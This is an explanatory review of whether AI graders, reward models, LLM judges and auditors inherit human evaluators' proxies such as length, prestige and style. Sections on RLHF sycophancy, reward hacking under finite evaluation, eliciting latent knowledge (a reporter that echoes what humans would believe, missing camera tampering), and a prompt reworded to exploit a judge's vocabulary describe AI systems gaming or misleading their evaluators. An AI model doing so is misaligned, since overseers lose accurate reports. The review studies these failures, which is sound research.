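# Whether AI Graders and Auditors Inherit the Proxies of the Human Evaluators They Replace

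## Proxies, AI graders and what it means to inherit

An AI grader is an AI system that gives a score, a rank or a verdict on a piece of work. Testing companies use such systems to mark essays, university staff have begun to try them on coursework, and at least one large research conference has let them comment on reviewers' drafts. The newer ones are mostly large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. AI developers use them to judge the answers of other AI systems and expect to need them more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a Google DeepMind plan that does not rely purely on human overseers once the systems they supervise become powerful enough. In most of these settings people did the judging first, and because they could seldom observe quality directly, they relied on signs of it. Whether AI graders rely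 on the same signs has to be tested, and the answer differs from case to case.

A teacher with sixty essays to mark in one evening wants to know whether each pupil understood the text and can argue from it, but finding out takes slow reading. Length, spelling and vocabulary are visible at a glance, and marks tend to follow them. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between human score and word count on almost 25,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10 (0 would mean no linear relation, 1 a perfect straight line). Some of that link is deserved, since a pupil with more to say needs more room, but the correlation doesn't show how much.

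A reviewer of a research paper wants to know whether the result is true and whether it matters. Checking could take weeks, so the reviewer may rely on the author's name, which is on the first page. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent reviewers the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague, and varied which author, if either, was named. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's name.

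Word count and the author's name both serve here as proxies, observable features that stand in for a target quality, such as understanding, correctness or scientific worth, that nobody can observe directly. Whether a feature is a mere proxy depends on the target. Spelling is part of the target in a language exam, but Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, studied a test that asks students how they would handle situations such as a quarrel in a project team. In that test, spelling is what specialists in educational measurement call a construct-irrelevant factor, a feature unrelated to the skill being assessed.

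The target is harder to define for research. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) acknowledges that no gold-standard label for a paper's quality exists, so it uses citations, awards and review scores, which it calls noisy proxies. According to *AutoResearch AI* (2026), researchers also have no agreed way to measure novelty, so evaluations rely on weak substitutes such as how much a paper differs from earlier ones.

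### Agreement and validity

Developers usually test an AI grader by comparing its marks with human marks, which they treat as correct. These human marks are called reference marks, or "gold labels" in many papers. Agreement is how closely the two sets of marks match. Studies report it as a correlation or as quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that penalises large differences more heavily than small ones. Kappa is 0 when two markers match no better than chance and 1 when they match exactly.

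Validity is how closely the marks follow the target quality, and high agreement does not establish it. A program that only counted words would reach a correlation of 0.71 with the human scores on those American essays. That is within the range of 0.47 to 0.93 that Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite for pairs of human markers on compulsory units of British psychology degrees. They add that two assessors can arrive at the same mark from entirely different evidence. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) argues similarly that in automated job interviews, a match with human ratings does not show that the candidate's answer justified the recommendation. Repeatability is even weaker evidence of validity. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small LLM judges whose results were highly repeatable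 but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

### Four kinds of machine evaluator

Scoring engines are the oldest kind of AI grader. A developer collects essays that people have marked, measures features of each text, and fits a formula that reproduces the marks as closely as possible. According to *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), the early systems e-rater and IntelliMetric predicted human scores from linguistic and mechanical features that engineers had chosen by hand. A human proxy enters the formula through the marks. If markers rewarded length, the best-fitting formula will tend to reward it too. In newer engines, an LLM measures the features. Walsh and Ivan used LLMs to look for signs of skills such as collaboration, and built their engine on 26,571 answers that trained raters had scored.

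A reward model learns to predict which of two answers to the same question human annotators will pick as better, so it also learns whatever swayed their choices. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, warn that annotators can miss subtle errors in long answers and favour answers that match their own false beliefs. They also cite low agreement between annotators, 66% and 63% in two well-known datasets. Developers then train a second model directly against the reward model's score, which can turn annotators' slight preference for longer answers into a strong tendency to write them.

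An LLM judge needs no marks for the task at all. Somebody gives a general-purpose LLM a list of criteria or a rubric (a description of what each grade requires) and asks for a score, or for the better of two texts. Human proxies have three ways in:

- **The training text.** It is full of people's opinions about who and what is good. When Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had an OpenAI model invent CVs for fictitious academics, the careers differed widely with the prestige of the university.
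- **Preference tuning.** The training on human preferences that turns a raw LLM into an assistant can add the annotators' tastes. It can also take a proxy out. Howell and colleagues suspect that developers have corrected for race and gender at this stage and left institutional status alone.
- **The rubric.** People write it, and a rubric that asks for sophisticated vocabulary will get marks for vocabulary.

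AI auditors inspect a model, benchmark, dataset or report for defects, usually in several steps and with tools. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, built one that recomputes findings from a US cancer registry, lists the analytical choices behind each, and reruns the analysis with defensible alternatives. This tests the quality of research much more directly than judging it by its title page. But auditors mostly look for things people have already put on a list of known defects or a checklist. Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, had LLMs score studies on eight dimensions, including statistical power, funding conflicts and preregistration (declaring the analysis plan in advance). Science reformers have promoted several of these for a decade or more. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics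 as Quality Filters in AI Review*, replies that such criteria are useful prompts for deliberation, but that nobody has established their worth as general signs of quality. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), says that automated review will find many real problems that people missed, and also that "science as checklist" may become policy.

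### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

For any one feature, researchers can compare how strongly people respond to it with how strongly the AI grader does.

| Outcome | Human evaluators respond to the feature | AI grader responds to the feature | What else one must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Yes | Yes, about as much | The response changes when the human marks, preferences or texts behind it change |
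| Amplification | Yes | More | Both responses on a common scale, or the feature's frequency in the work each side selects |
| Substitution | No | Yes | Enough human marks to rule out a small human effect |
| Escape | Yes | No, or much less | The marks still follow the target quality |

The last row needs its extra condition because a grader that gives every essay the same mark has escaped every proxy.

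Corsi and colleagues compared human marks with those of three LLMs on student assignments from three British universities, and their results illustrate most of the table. Length, together with density of information, was the strongest predictor of both the human marks and the LLMs' combined marks. This is consistent with inheritance, but also with longer assignments being better and both sets of marks reflecting that. Sentence complexity is a clearer candidate for substitution, since it predicted the LLMs' marks but had no detectable relation to the human ones.

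Overall, the models amplified the proxies. Surface features of the writing and the institution together accounted for 38.5% of the variation in the combined machine marks, against 11.1% in the human marks. Averaging three models explains part of that gap because it removes random scatter, but the figure for each model alone was still at least 32%. Whether the models also amplified the effect of length alone depends on the scale. One step up the length-and-information measure added slightly fewer marks from the machines than from people (0.84 against 0.98), but the machines used a narrower range of marks, and the increase was larger relative to that range.

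*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) hints at something similar in French exams. On essays that divided the human raters, the models kept relying on linguistic features, while the raters seemed to use other information as well.

On the American school essays, an LLM may have relied less on length than the human graders did. Human scores correlated 0.71 with length, while scores from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B correlated only 0.47. Kucia and colleagues read this as closer adherence to the rubric. It could also be noise, since random error in marks lowers their correlation with everything, including length. On a set of essays by learners of English, the correlation was higher for the same model (0.33) than for people (0.18). Each result therefore applies to a particular combination of grader, feature and task, and a statement such as "LLMs have escaped length bias" has no clear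 meaning unless all three are specified.

### Why the human side needs a test too

The table's human column is empty for many experiments. Walsh and Ivan padded answers with a restatement of the scenario, which made them 77% longer, but the engine's average score hardly changed (from 3.11 to 3.12 on a scale of 1 to 5). No human raters scored the padded answers, so the engine may have avoided inheriting a human preference for longer answers, or the raters it learned from may never have had one. Both authors work for Acuity Insights, the company behind the engine, which is another reason to want human scores for comparison.

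Howell and colleagues leave a similar gap. Their LLM gave the same papers lower quality scores when they carried the name of a less prestigious university, and earlier experiments found that human reviewers favour prestige too. But those experiments used other papers and other signals of status. Huber and colleagues, for example, measured the effect of a Nobel laureate's name, so comparing the two results can't show whether the LLM amplifies the human bias.

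A human baseline, meaning the same test run on human evaluators, can also overturn a conclusion. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five LLMs judged assessments of the risk that merchants pose to payment companies. GPT-5.1 looked harsh on its own work because it gave scores 0.33 points lower than the other LLMs did. Compared with 26 experts from the payment industry, however, it was only 0.01 points lower, and the LLM judges as a group were lenient by 0.46 points. The experts could be wrong, since a baseline records only what people do. That is enough to classify an outcome, but it doesn't establish which marks are right.

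### What people expect, and what each kind of evidence can show

Many people expect machines to copy human bias, because scoring engines learn from marks people gave and LLMs learn from text people wrote. Crockett (2026), in *Daedalus*, calls the belief that machines avoid this bias an "illusion of objectivity". Crockett argues that LLMs reflect the viewpoints of their engineers and of the people represented in the training data, and that automation entrenches the dominant viewpoints while hiding them.

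Others expect AI graders to have biases of their own. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) cites work that traces departures from human judgement to hidden rules of thumb in the models. LLM judges also favour text they generated themselves, a preference they seem unlikely to have inherited from human graders. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, later research linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the model.

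The hopeful expectation is that machines can be fairer than people. Human raters differ in severity and get tired, and a developer can remove the author's name from a paper before the machine receives it. In an article in JMIR, a journal of digital health, the biologist Oded Rechavi said that AI could remove some of the systemic biases of peer review. In the same article, Booeshaghi objected that the review tool QED came without the validation its claims required. Removing names also does not always hide who wrote a paper. GPT-4o-mini, the model that Howell and colleagues tested, identified who had really written 6 out of 10 papers until the researchers reworked the titles and abstracts. All three expectations can hold for a single grader, which might keep a bias toward length, acquire one toward its own prose and lose one toward famous names.

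The evidence on these expectations includes theory, one-feature tests and training experiments. Theory derives what a machine will learn from flawed human marks under stated assumptions, which may not fit a given grader. One-feature tests change one thing in a piece of work, such as its length or style, and record the change in score. They show that the feature affects the score but not how the grader came to respond to it, and testers can only find effects of features they think to change. *BiasScope* (2026) describes existing work as largely limited to confirming known biases. Training experiments can show where a bias came from, because researchers can alter the human ratings and see whether the grader changes too. However, a result from a small model trained on chosen data may not carry over to a commercial model whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

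Comparisons on real work, like that of Corsi and colleagues, show how large the effects are in practice, but length and content vary together in real essays, so their effects are hard to separate. Once a system is deployed, the people it assesses also react to it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a loop in which automated reviewers favor manuscripts that suit them and authors adapt. Researchers studying such settings rarely have human verdicts on the same work. Surveys of proposed tools and of audit reports show which signs the builders chose to look for. Hullman, for example, found 23 recent papers that tie machine-detectable signals to research quality. Researchers would need to experiment on a tool to learn whether its verdicts depend on those signals.

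## What theory predicts when a machine learns from human marks

Developers usually fit a scoring engine to human marks by minimizing the squared error of its predictions. If two markers give the same essay 4 and 6, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 5. With enough data and a flexible enough formula, the engine therefore estimates the average mark that people give to work of that kind. Averaging cancels out random disagreement between markers but keeps any error that most of them share.

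Something similar happens when a model copies what experts do instead of predicting a number. *Transcendence* (2024) describes a chess model that was trained only on games by players below a set skill level but could outplay them. If the model always picks its most probable move, it in effect takes a majority vote among the players, which filters out their individual blunders. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that this requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated. If most of the players made the same blunder, the model would copy it.

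### A worked example

Suppose that every human mark H follows the formula

H = Q + 0.5L + noise

where Q is the quality of the work, L is its length, and the noise covers the marker's mood, fatigue and luck. The three vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Length is worth nothing in itself here, but markers reward it at half the rate at which they reward quality. A machine fitted to a large number of such marks learns M = Q + 0.5L. The table compares it with a single human marker and with a perfect grader that reports Q.

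| Grader | Correlation with another person's mark | Correlation with quality | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human marker (H) | 0.556 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Fitted machine (M) | 0.745 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| Perfect grader (Q) | 0.667 | 1 | 0 |

A developer who chose between the last two graders by their agreement with human marks would pick the biased one. The two graders' agreement scores are even closer if longer work also tends to be better. With a correlation of 0.5 between Q and L, the machine's agreement is 0.798 and the perfect grader's is 0.754.

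Both also agree with a human marker more closely than two human markers agree with each other, because only one of the two sets of marks being compared is noisy. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which used an LLM judge to score participants' work, calls agreement among people the practical ceiling for an automated scorer. In this example, a machine can exceed that ceiling whether or not it has copied the markers' bias.

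The fitted machine still measures quality much more accurately than one person does, but it also responds more consistently to length. Suppose Q, L and the noise follow normal distributions and a school picks the top 10% of essays. If it uses human marks, the chosen essays are 0.58 standard deviations longer than average, compared with 0.78 if it uses the machine's marks. The gain in quality grows in the same proportion, from 1.17 to 1.57 standard deviations. This counts as amplification because the selection depends more on the proxy, even though the machine gives length the same weight of 0.5 that people did.

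The same reasoning gives a rough test for real data. If a machine only removed the noise from human marks, the share of variation that a feature explains in the machine's marks would equal the share it explains in human marks divided by the correlation between two human markers. In the student assignments that Corsi and colleagues studied, surface features and the institution explained 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Removing noise could raise that to about 24% if human markers correlated at only 0.47, the lowest figure they cite. For each of the three LLMs, the share was at least 32%. Unless the markers of those assignments agreed unusually poorly, the LLMs relied more heavily than people did on these features or on others that tend to go with them.

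The example assumes that the machine can observe Q. Suppose instead that it can only count words, and that quality and length have a correlation of 0.5. Length now predicts quality as well as the markers' bias, so the best prediction of a human mark is 1.0 × L, which doubles the weight on length. A machine that measures quality poorly can therefore put more weight on a proxy than the human markers did, even with unlimited data.

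Agreement between machines and human raters can sometimes reveal bias in the raters. *Averaging Bias* (2026) considers people who judge whether a summary is faithful to its source. In its model, an unbiased rater accepts a summary only if every part is faithful. One automated scorer applies the same strict rule, and another reports the fraction of faithful parts. If the machine judges each part accurately enough, the strict scorer must correlate better with unbiased raters than the averaging scorer does, so if it does not, the raters must be biased. The proof needs a precise definition of a correct verdict, which essay marking and peer review lack.

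Treating disagreement between annotators as noise is also an assumption. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found in a case study of labelled text that much of the disagreement came from stable differences between annotators, some of whom consistently sided with each other. Averaging such labels produces a compromise between several readings of the task, which may not match anyone's view.

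### When preference training increases sycophancy

Developers also use fitted scores to change the system that produces the work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, they train a chatbot to give answers that a reward model scores highly. Chatbots often become more sycophantic during this training, meaning that they become more likely to endorse a user's stated belief even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which this happens.

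Take a prompt that contains a false belief. The untrained model could give many different answers, each with some probability. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, and let r be the reward for the answer. Training pushes the reward up, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The number β measures how hard the developer pushes. The rate of endorsement then changes by exactly

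Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr), and both Z and the covariance refer to the untrained model's answers. Sycophancy on this prompt increases if and only if the covariance is positive. Under weak pressure, this reduces to whether endorsing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Suppose the untrained model endorses the false belief 30% of the time, and every endorsing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one. The rate rises to 41% at β = 1 and to 76% at β = 4. The reward model is equally biased in both cases, but a higher β means stronger optimization pressure. Picking the highest-scoring of N sampled answers has a similar effect, with a larger N acting like a larger β.

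The effect of training also depends on the starting model. If the model almost never endorses the belief, moderate pressure changes almost nothing, because training multiplies a probability of endorsement that is already tiny. Under strong pressure, a few endorsing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh all the others and reverse the direction of the change, even though a comparison of average rewards would miss them.

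The reward gap comes from the people who compared the answers. Reward models are usually based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Shapira and colleagues show that, if people's choices fit this model, the sign of the gap depends only on pairs in which one answer endorses the belief and the other corrects it. The average log-odds that people prefer the endorsing answer, taken over all such pairs, determines the sign.

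A reward model can give correction the higher reward even when people choose the endorsing answer in most comparisons, because strong preferences in a few cases can outweigh mild ones in many. Suppose people choose the endorsing answer with probability 0.6 in nine pairs out of ten, and the correction with probability 0.99 in the tenth. Endorsing answers win 54% of the comparisons, but the average log-odds of endorsement are slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward model gives correction the higher reward.

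Raters may prefer an answer that endorses a falsehood because it seems more supportive or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

To measure how often public reward models have such a gap, they generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt containing a false belief. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward favoured correction on most. When they picked the highest-scoring of N answers, the sign of the gap predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell.

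The formula holds for any feature of an answer, including length. If a developer trained a writing system against the machine in the worked example, and the distributions were normal, average quality would rise by β standard deviations and average length by half that amount. A later section covers experiments that measure such growth in trained models.

### Errors that raters share

Developers often check human ratings by measuring whether raters agree with each other, or with their own earlier ratings. These checks catch careless raters but can't detect an error that every rater makes, which may even raise agreement. If the markers in the worked example stopped rewarding length, the correlation between two of them would fall from 0.556 to 0.5, because their shared bias had made their marks more similar.

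Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that raters under sustained strain, for example after repeated exposure to distressing material, start to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of the ratings come from people in that state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the validating answer by δ, the overall probability of choosing it rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, that probability rises from 50% to 53%. Collecting more ratings under the same working conditions does not remove this bias.

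A reward model that exactly fits this small, three-point difference gives the validating answer an advantage of about 0.12. Policy training then multiplies that answer's odds against the alternative by e^(0.12β), so at β = 10 the odds more than triple.

Shared conditions also make the average rating less precise, because when raters in a group tend to err together, each new rating adds less information. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, the standard formula gives an effective sample of about 48. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters. The loss of precision doesn't change the size of the systematic shift, which would remain even if every rater worked independently. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim to have found the effect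 in any deployed model.

Raters may also have no settled opinion to report. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such inconsistency would average out if it were purely random, but in a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

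That is strong evidence that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, but weaker evidence about which verdicts are right. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link may come from the rating scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

Consistency checks also don't detect when annotators interpret a term differently than intended. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can pass every repeat test by applying the same interpretation every time. Detecting the problem requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups respond to the same items.

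The problem remains when machines check each other. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) analyses a method that ranks models by how often they disagree with the majority of models. The method fully penalises errors that a model doesn't share with the majority, but shared errors lower the model's disagreement, so the method rewards conformity to a biased majority. Lopsided label noise can create this shared bias, but noise that is equally likely in both directions does not. *JABER* (2026) addresses the problem by treating agreement as the result of either a correct label or a shared bias, and it continues to consider both explanations as new judgements arrive. Such corrections are among the methods for testing a grader when the human marks are in doubt.

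### Effort moves to what the grader measures

The discussion so far has assumed that whoever produces the work ignores how it is graded. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models what happens when they take the grading into account. The paper starts from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills on the test.

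In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The school sets a bonus for test scores, and a larger bonus leads the teacher to put more effort into basic skills. If the two tasks are substitutes, meaning that work on one makes work on the other harder, the teacher also cuts back on higher-order thinking. If they are complements, the bonus encourages both.

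When the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus per unit of basic skill equals the value of that unit minus the value of whatever it displaces. If both kinds of effort are equally valuable and each extra unit on basic skills displaces half a unit on thinking skills, the best bonus is half what it would be with no displacement. If a full unit is displaced, the best bonus is zero. The school can't pay for thinking skills directly, so it can encourage them only by paying less for basic skills.

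Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a building contractor whose work is worthless without attention to detail, which nobody can measure. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and divide it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to put all of this effort into speed, so a fixed wage is best even for a contractor who doesn't mind financial risk.

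Marks serve as the bonus when pupils, researchers or job applicants know what a grader responds to. In the worked example, two units of length raise a pupil's mark as much as one unit of quality, so padding is the easier way to gain marks whenever a unit of length takes less than half the effort of a unit of quality. This is also true under human marking, but if a school admits pupils by rank, padding improves a pupil's chances more reliably under machine marking, because luck no longer hides part of the effect. The return to quality rises by the same factor, so pupils have more reason to put effort into length and quality at the expense of anything neither grader measures, perhaps originality.

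*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the argument to AI systems, treating them as the ones responding to incentives. A developer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can hardly specify a reward for accommodating other drivers, and training the car hard on the first goal may make it worse at the second. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) likewise applies the multitask model to AI systems whose evaluation is limited. The analogy is imperfect. Measured and unmeasured tasks compete for a teacher's limited hours, but it is less clear what they compete for in a model. It may be space in an answer or the model's capacity, and sometimes training can improve both kinds of task together.

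### Reporting what a human would believe

A grader may have enough information to get the right answer and still give the one that people would have given. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while a person watches through a camera. The AI can predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. In some sequences, the diamond is stolen but a doctored camera image still shows it in place. To predict that image, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering.

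The developer adds a component, called the reporter, that answers questions about what the AI has worked out. People can supply correct answers only in simple cases where the video shows everything that matters, so the developer trains the reporter on those. Two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts the AI's own picture of the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers in the simple cases but differ when the evidence misleads people. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *ELK prize results*, describes two worlds that produce identical images, though the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, so the human simulator must give the same answer in both.

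If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator reproduces them and so fits the data better than the truthful reporter. Similarly, in the worked example, the fitted machine M, which gives the mark an average marker would give, has a mean squared error of 1 against human marks, while the perfect grader's is 1.25. Training to predict those marks therefore selects M, however well the machine could have recognised quality. An AI auditor trained on defects that human reviewers found may likewise report what a reviewer would have noticed and omit a defect it could have detected.

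Better labels help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues observe that even with perfect answers the two reporters behave identically in training, so nothing in the data favours the truthful one. Friedl and Ward (2026) turned this into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proving that no training method that relies on feedback and looks only at an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. Some of these methods may still produce honest systems most of the time, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that inspect a model's internal workings.

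*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to avoid the human simulator by varying the quality of the oversight. During training, the model is told how reliable an evaluator is and learns to give the answers that evaluator would approve. At deployment, the developer asks for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This depends on the model extrapolating beyond any evaluator it has seen, and it might instead imagine a more careful human who still has the usual blind spots.

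### How far the theory reaches

None of these results gives the size of the effect in a particular grader. The weight of 0.5 in the worked example is invented, and the covariance formula requires a particular reward model's rewards for a particular chatbot's answers. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, and warn that real systems, which have neither, could behave differently. How far a model moves in training isn't a reliable guide to the damage either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that a small change can be enough to exploit a scoring error close to the starting point, while a large one may take the model to where the score is accurate.

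The averaging argument doesn't apply to an LLM judge that nobody fitted to marks for the task, since there is no set of marks whose average it estimates. The American essay scores from Kucia and colleagues fit the argument poorly. If a machine had learned the average human mark, its marks would follow essay length at least as closely as the individual human marks did, but Llama-3.1-70B's followed it less closely. Instruction-tuned models in the study (LLMs trained to follow requests) also tended to mark more harshly than people. Harshness alone wouldn't affect who is selected, because subtracting the same amount from every mark leaves the order unchanged.

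The covariance result does apply to such judges, because it makes no assumption about where a score comes from. Wahi describes a production system whose revised prompt used vocabulary that an LLM judge favoured. The share of explanations passing the judge's check rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

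## Experiments that change one feature of the work

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them the same CV under different names. A one-feature test does the same to a grader, by changing something that has no bearing on the quality of the work and comparing the average scores. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, write the condition for an unbiased judge as

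E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where x is the original work, T is the change, s is the score and E is the average. If the judge picks the better of two answers instead of giving scores, the tester can attach a label to one answer, move it to the other, and count how often the verdict follows the label.

The test only works if T leaves the quality unchanged. Changing an author's name doesn't affect quality, but adding sentences might, because a longer answer can be more useful. Testers can check by asking people whether the two versions are equally good, which also supplies a human baseline. Most testers skip this step, but Xu and colleagues did it for rewrites that added a few filler phrases or scholarly words, and their human raters judged the quality unchanged.

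### Grammar, length and layout

In an early experiment, reported in *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had people and LLMs judge the same answers. GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the quality of the English and the number of false statements, and Wu and Aji corrected the answers by hand. One false answer advised stressed people to drink ten cups of coffee a day. A group of 377 crowd workers, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1 each judged 5,280 pairs of answers, and 20 experts with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The table shows how many points a correct answer of about 100 words lost with each flaw.

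| Flaw | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 | 269 | 194 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |
| About three major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |

The columns have different scales because people called more ties and contradicted each other more often than the models did, which narrows the gaps between their ratings. It is therefore safer to compare ratios within a column than ratings across columns. Experts took off a fifth as much for bad grammar as for major falsehoods, while GPT-4, Claude-1 and the crowd workers all took off slightly more for bad grammar than for major falsehoods.

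The crowd workers hardly reacted to any of the flaws and seem to have missed most of the false statements, while GPT-4 often noticed them, so the results don't show that the LLMs inherited the crowd's priorities. In its written justifications, GPT-4 sometimes pointed out major errors in a long answer and still preferred it to a short correct one. The LLMs also agreed with each other far more than with either group of people (a kappa of 0.51, against 0.14 at most). The experiment is limited because GPT-4 wrote a fresh answer for each condition, so the versions differed in more than the intended flaw, and because the expert ratings rest on only about 33 comparisons per version.

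*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a single-author paper by an independent researcher, made a similar comparison of layout with newer judges. It gave five LLMs pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o.

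Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five LLMs chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The LLMs seem to amplify a mild human preference, or they may have one that people don't share, since with only 60 human verdicts the true human rate could easily be anywhere from 44% to 70%. Results from Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, hint that the human preference is real. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* reports that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models once the ranking controlled for length and style, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. But models that format heavily may differ in other ways that voters like.

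The newer judges differ in how they respond to length. Wu and Aji had found that both people and LLMs favoured longer answers, GPT-4 the most and experts the least. Soumik used filler to make answers almost three times as long. Llama (0.44), Gemini Pro (0.40) and Gemini Flash (0.24) still favoured the padded version, GPT-4o was neutral (−0.04), and Claude leaned toward the shorter one (−0.12). Claude's score is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, too few to establish a preference for shorter answers. The paper still contains a broader claim that judges now prefer concise answers, but that claim comes from an earlier analysis that didn't separate the effect of an answer's length from that of its position in the pair. All five judges chose the complete answer over one cut to 40% of its length 88% to 100% of the time, so they could detect missing content.

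The order of the answers seems to matter less than it did, but it can still change the verdicts of judges that have no overall preference for the first answer. GPT-4 and Claude-1 leaned toward whichever answer came first, while Wu and Aji's experts leaned toward the second. In Soumik's test, no judge had a position bias above 0.04, but the two answers were identical, so a tie was the obvious verdict. Soumik also had Claude Sonnet 4 judge pairs of real chatbot answers in both orders and counted any contradiction as a tie. Under this rule, 32.8% of the pairs ended in ties. A more demanding prompt reduced this to 12.5%, mainly because Claude contradicted itself less often.

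LLM reviewers also give higher scores to prose that an LLM has polished. In an experiment in *LLM-REVal* (2025), an LLM rephrased human-written research papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. The average score from LLM reviewers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once 40% of the text had been rephrased. A preference for longer papers can't explain this preference for machine prose, because the LLM-authored papers in the same study were shorter than the human ones, though they used longer words.

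These findings matter because style and substance do not always go together. *Style Outweighs Substance* suggests that in chatbot answers they often diverge. LLM judges' preferences among models did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following.

### Labels, comments and variable names

Some experiments leave the answer unchanged and add a claim about its origin. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash with labels saying that an answer came from an expert, a human, an LLM or an unknown source, or that it dated from 1950 or 2025. Both judges favoured answers credited to experts, followed by those credited to other humans, LLMs and unknown sources, in that order. In one of the two datasets, Gemini chose the first answer 83% of the time when the labels credited it to a human and the second to an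 LLM, and 61% when the labels were swapped. In the other dataset, the same swap lowered the rate only from 56% to 50%. The effects were generally larger for creative writing than for factual explanations.

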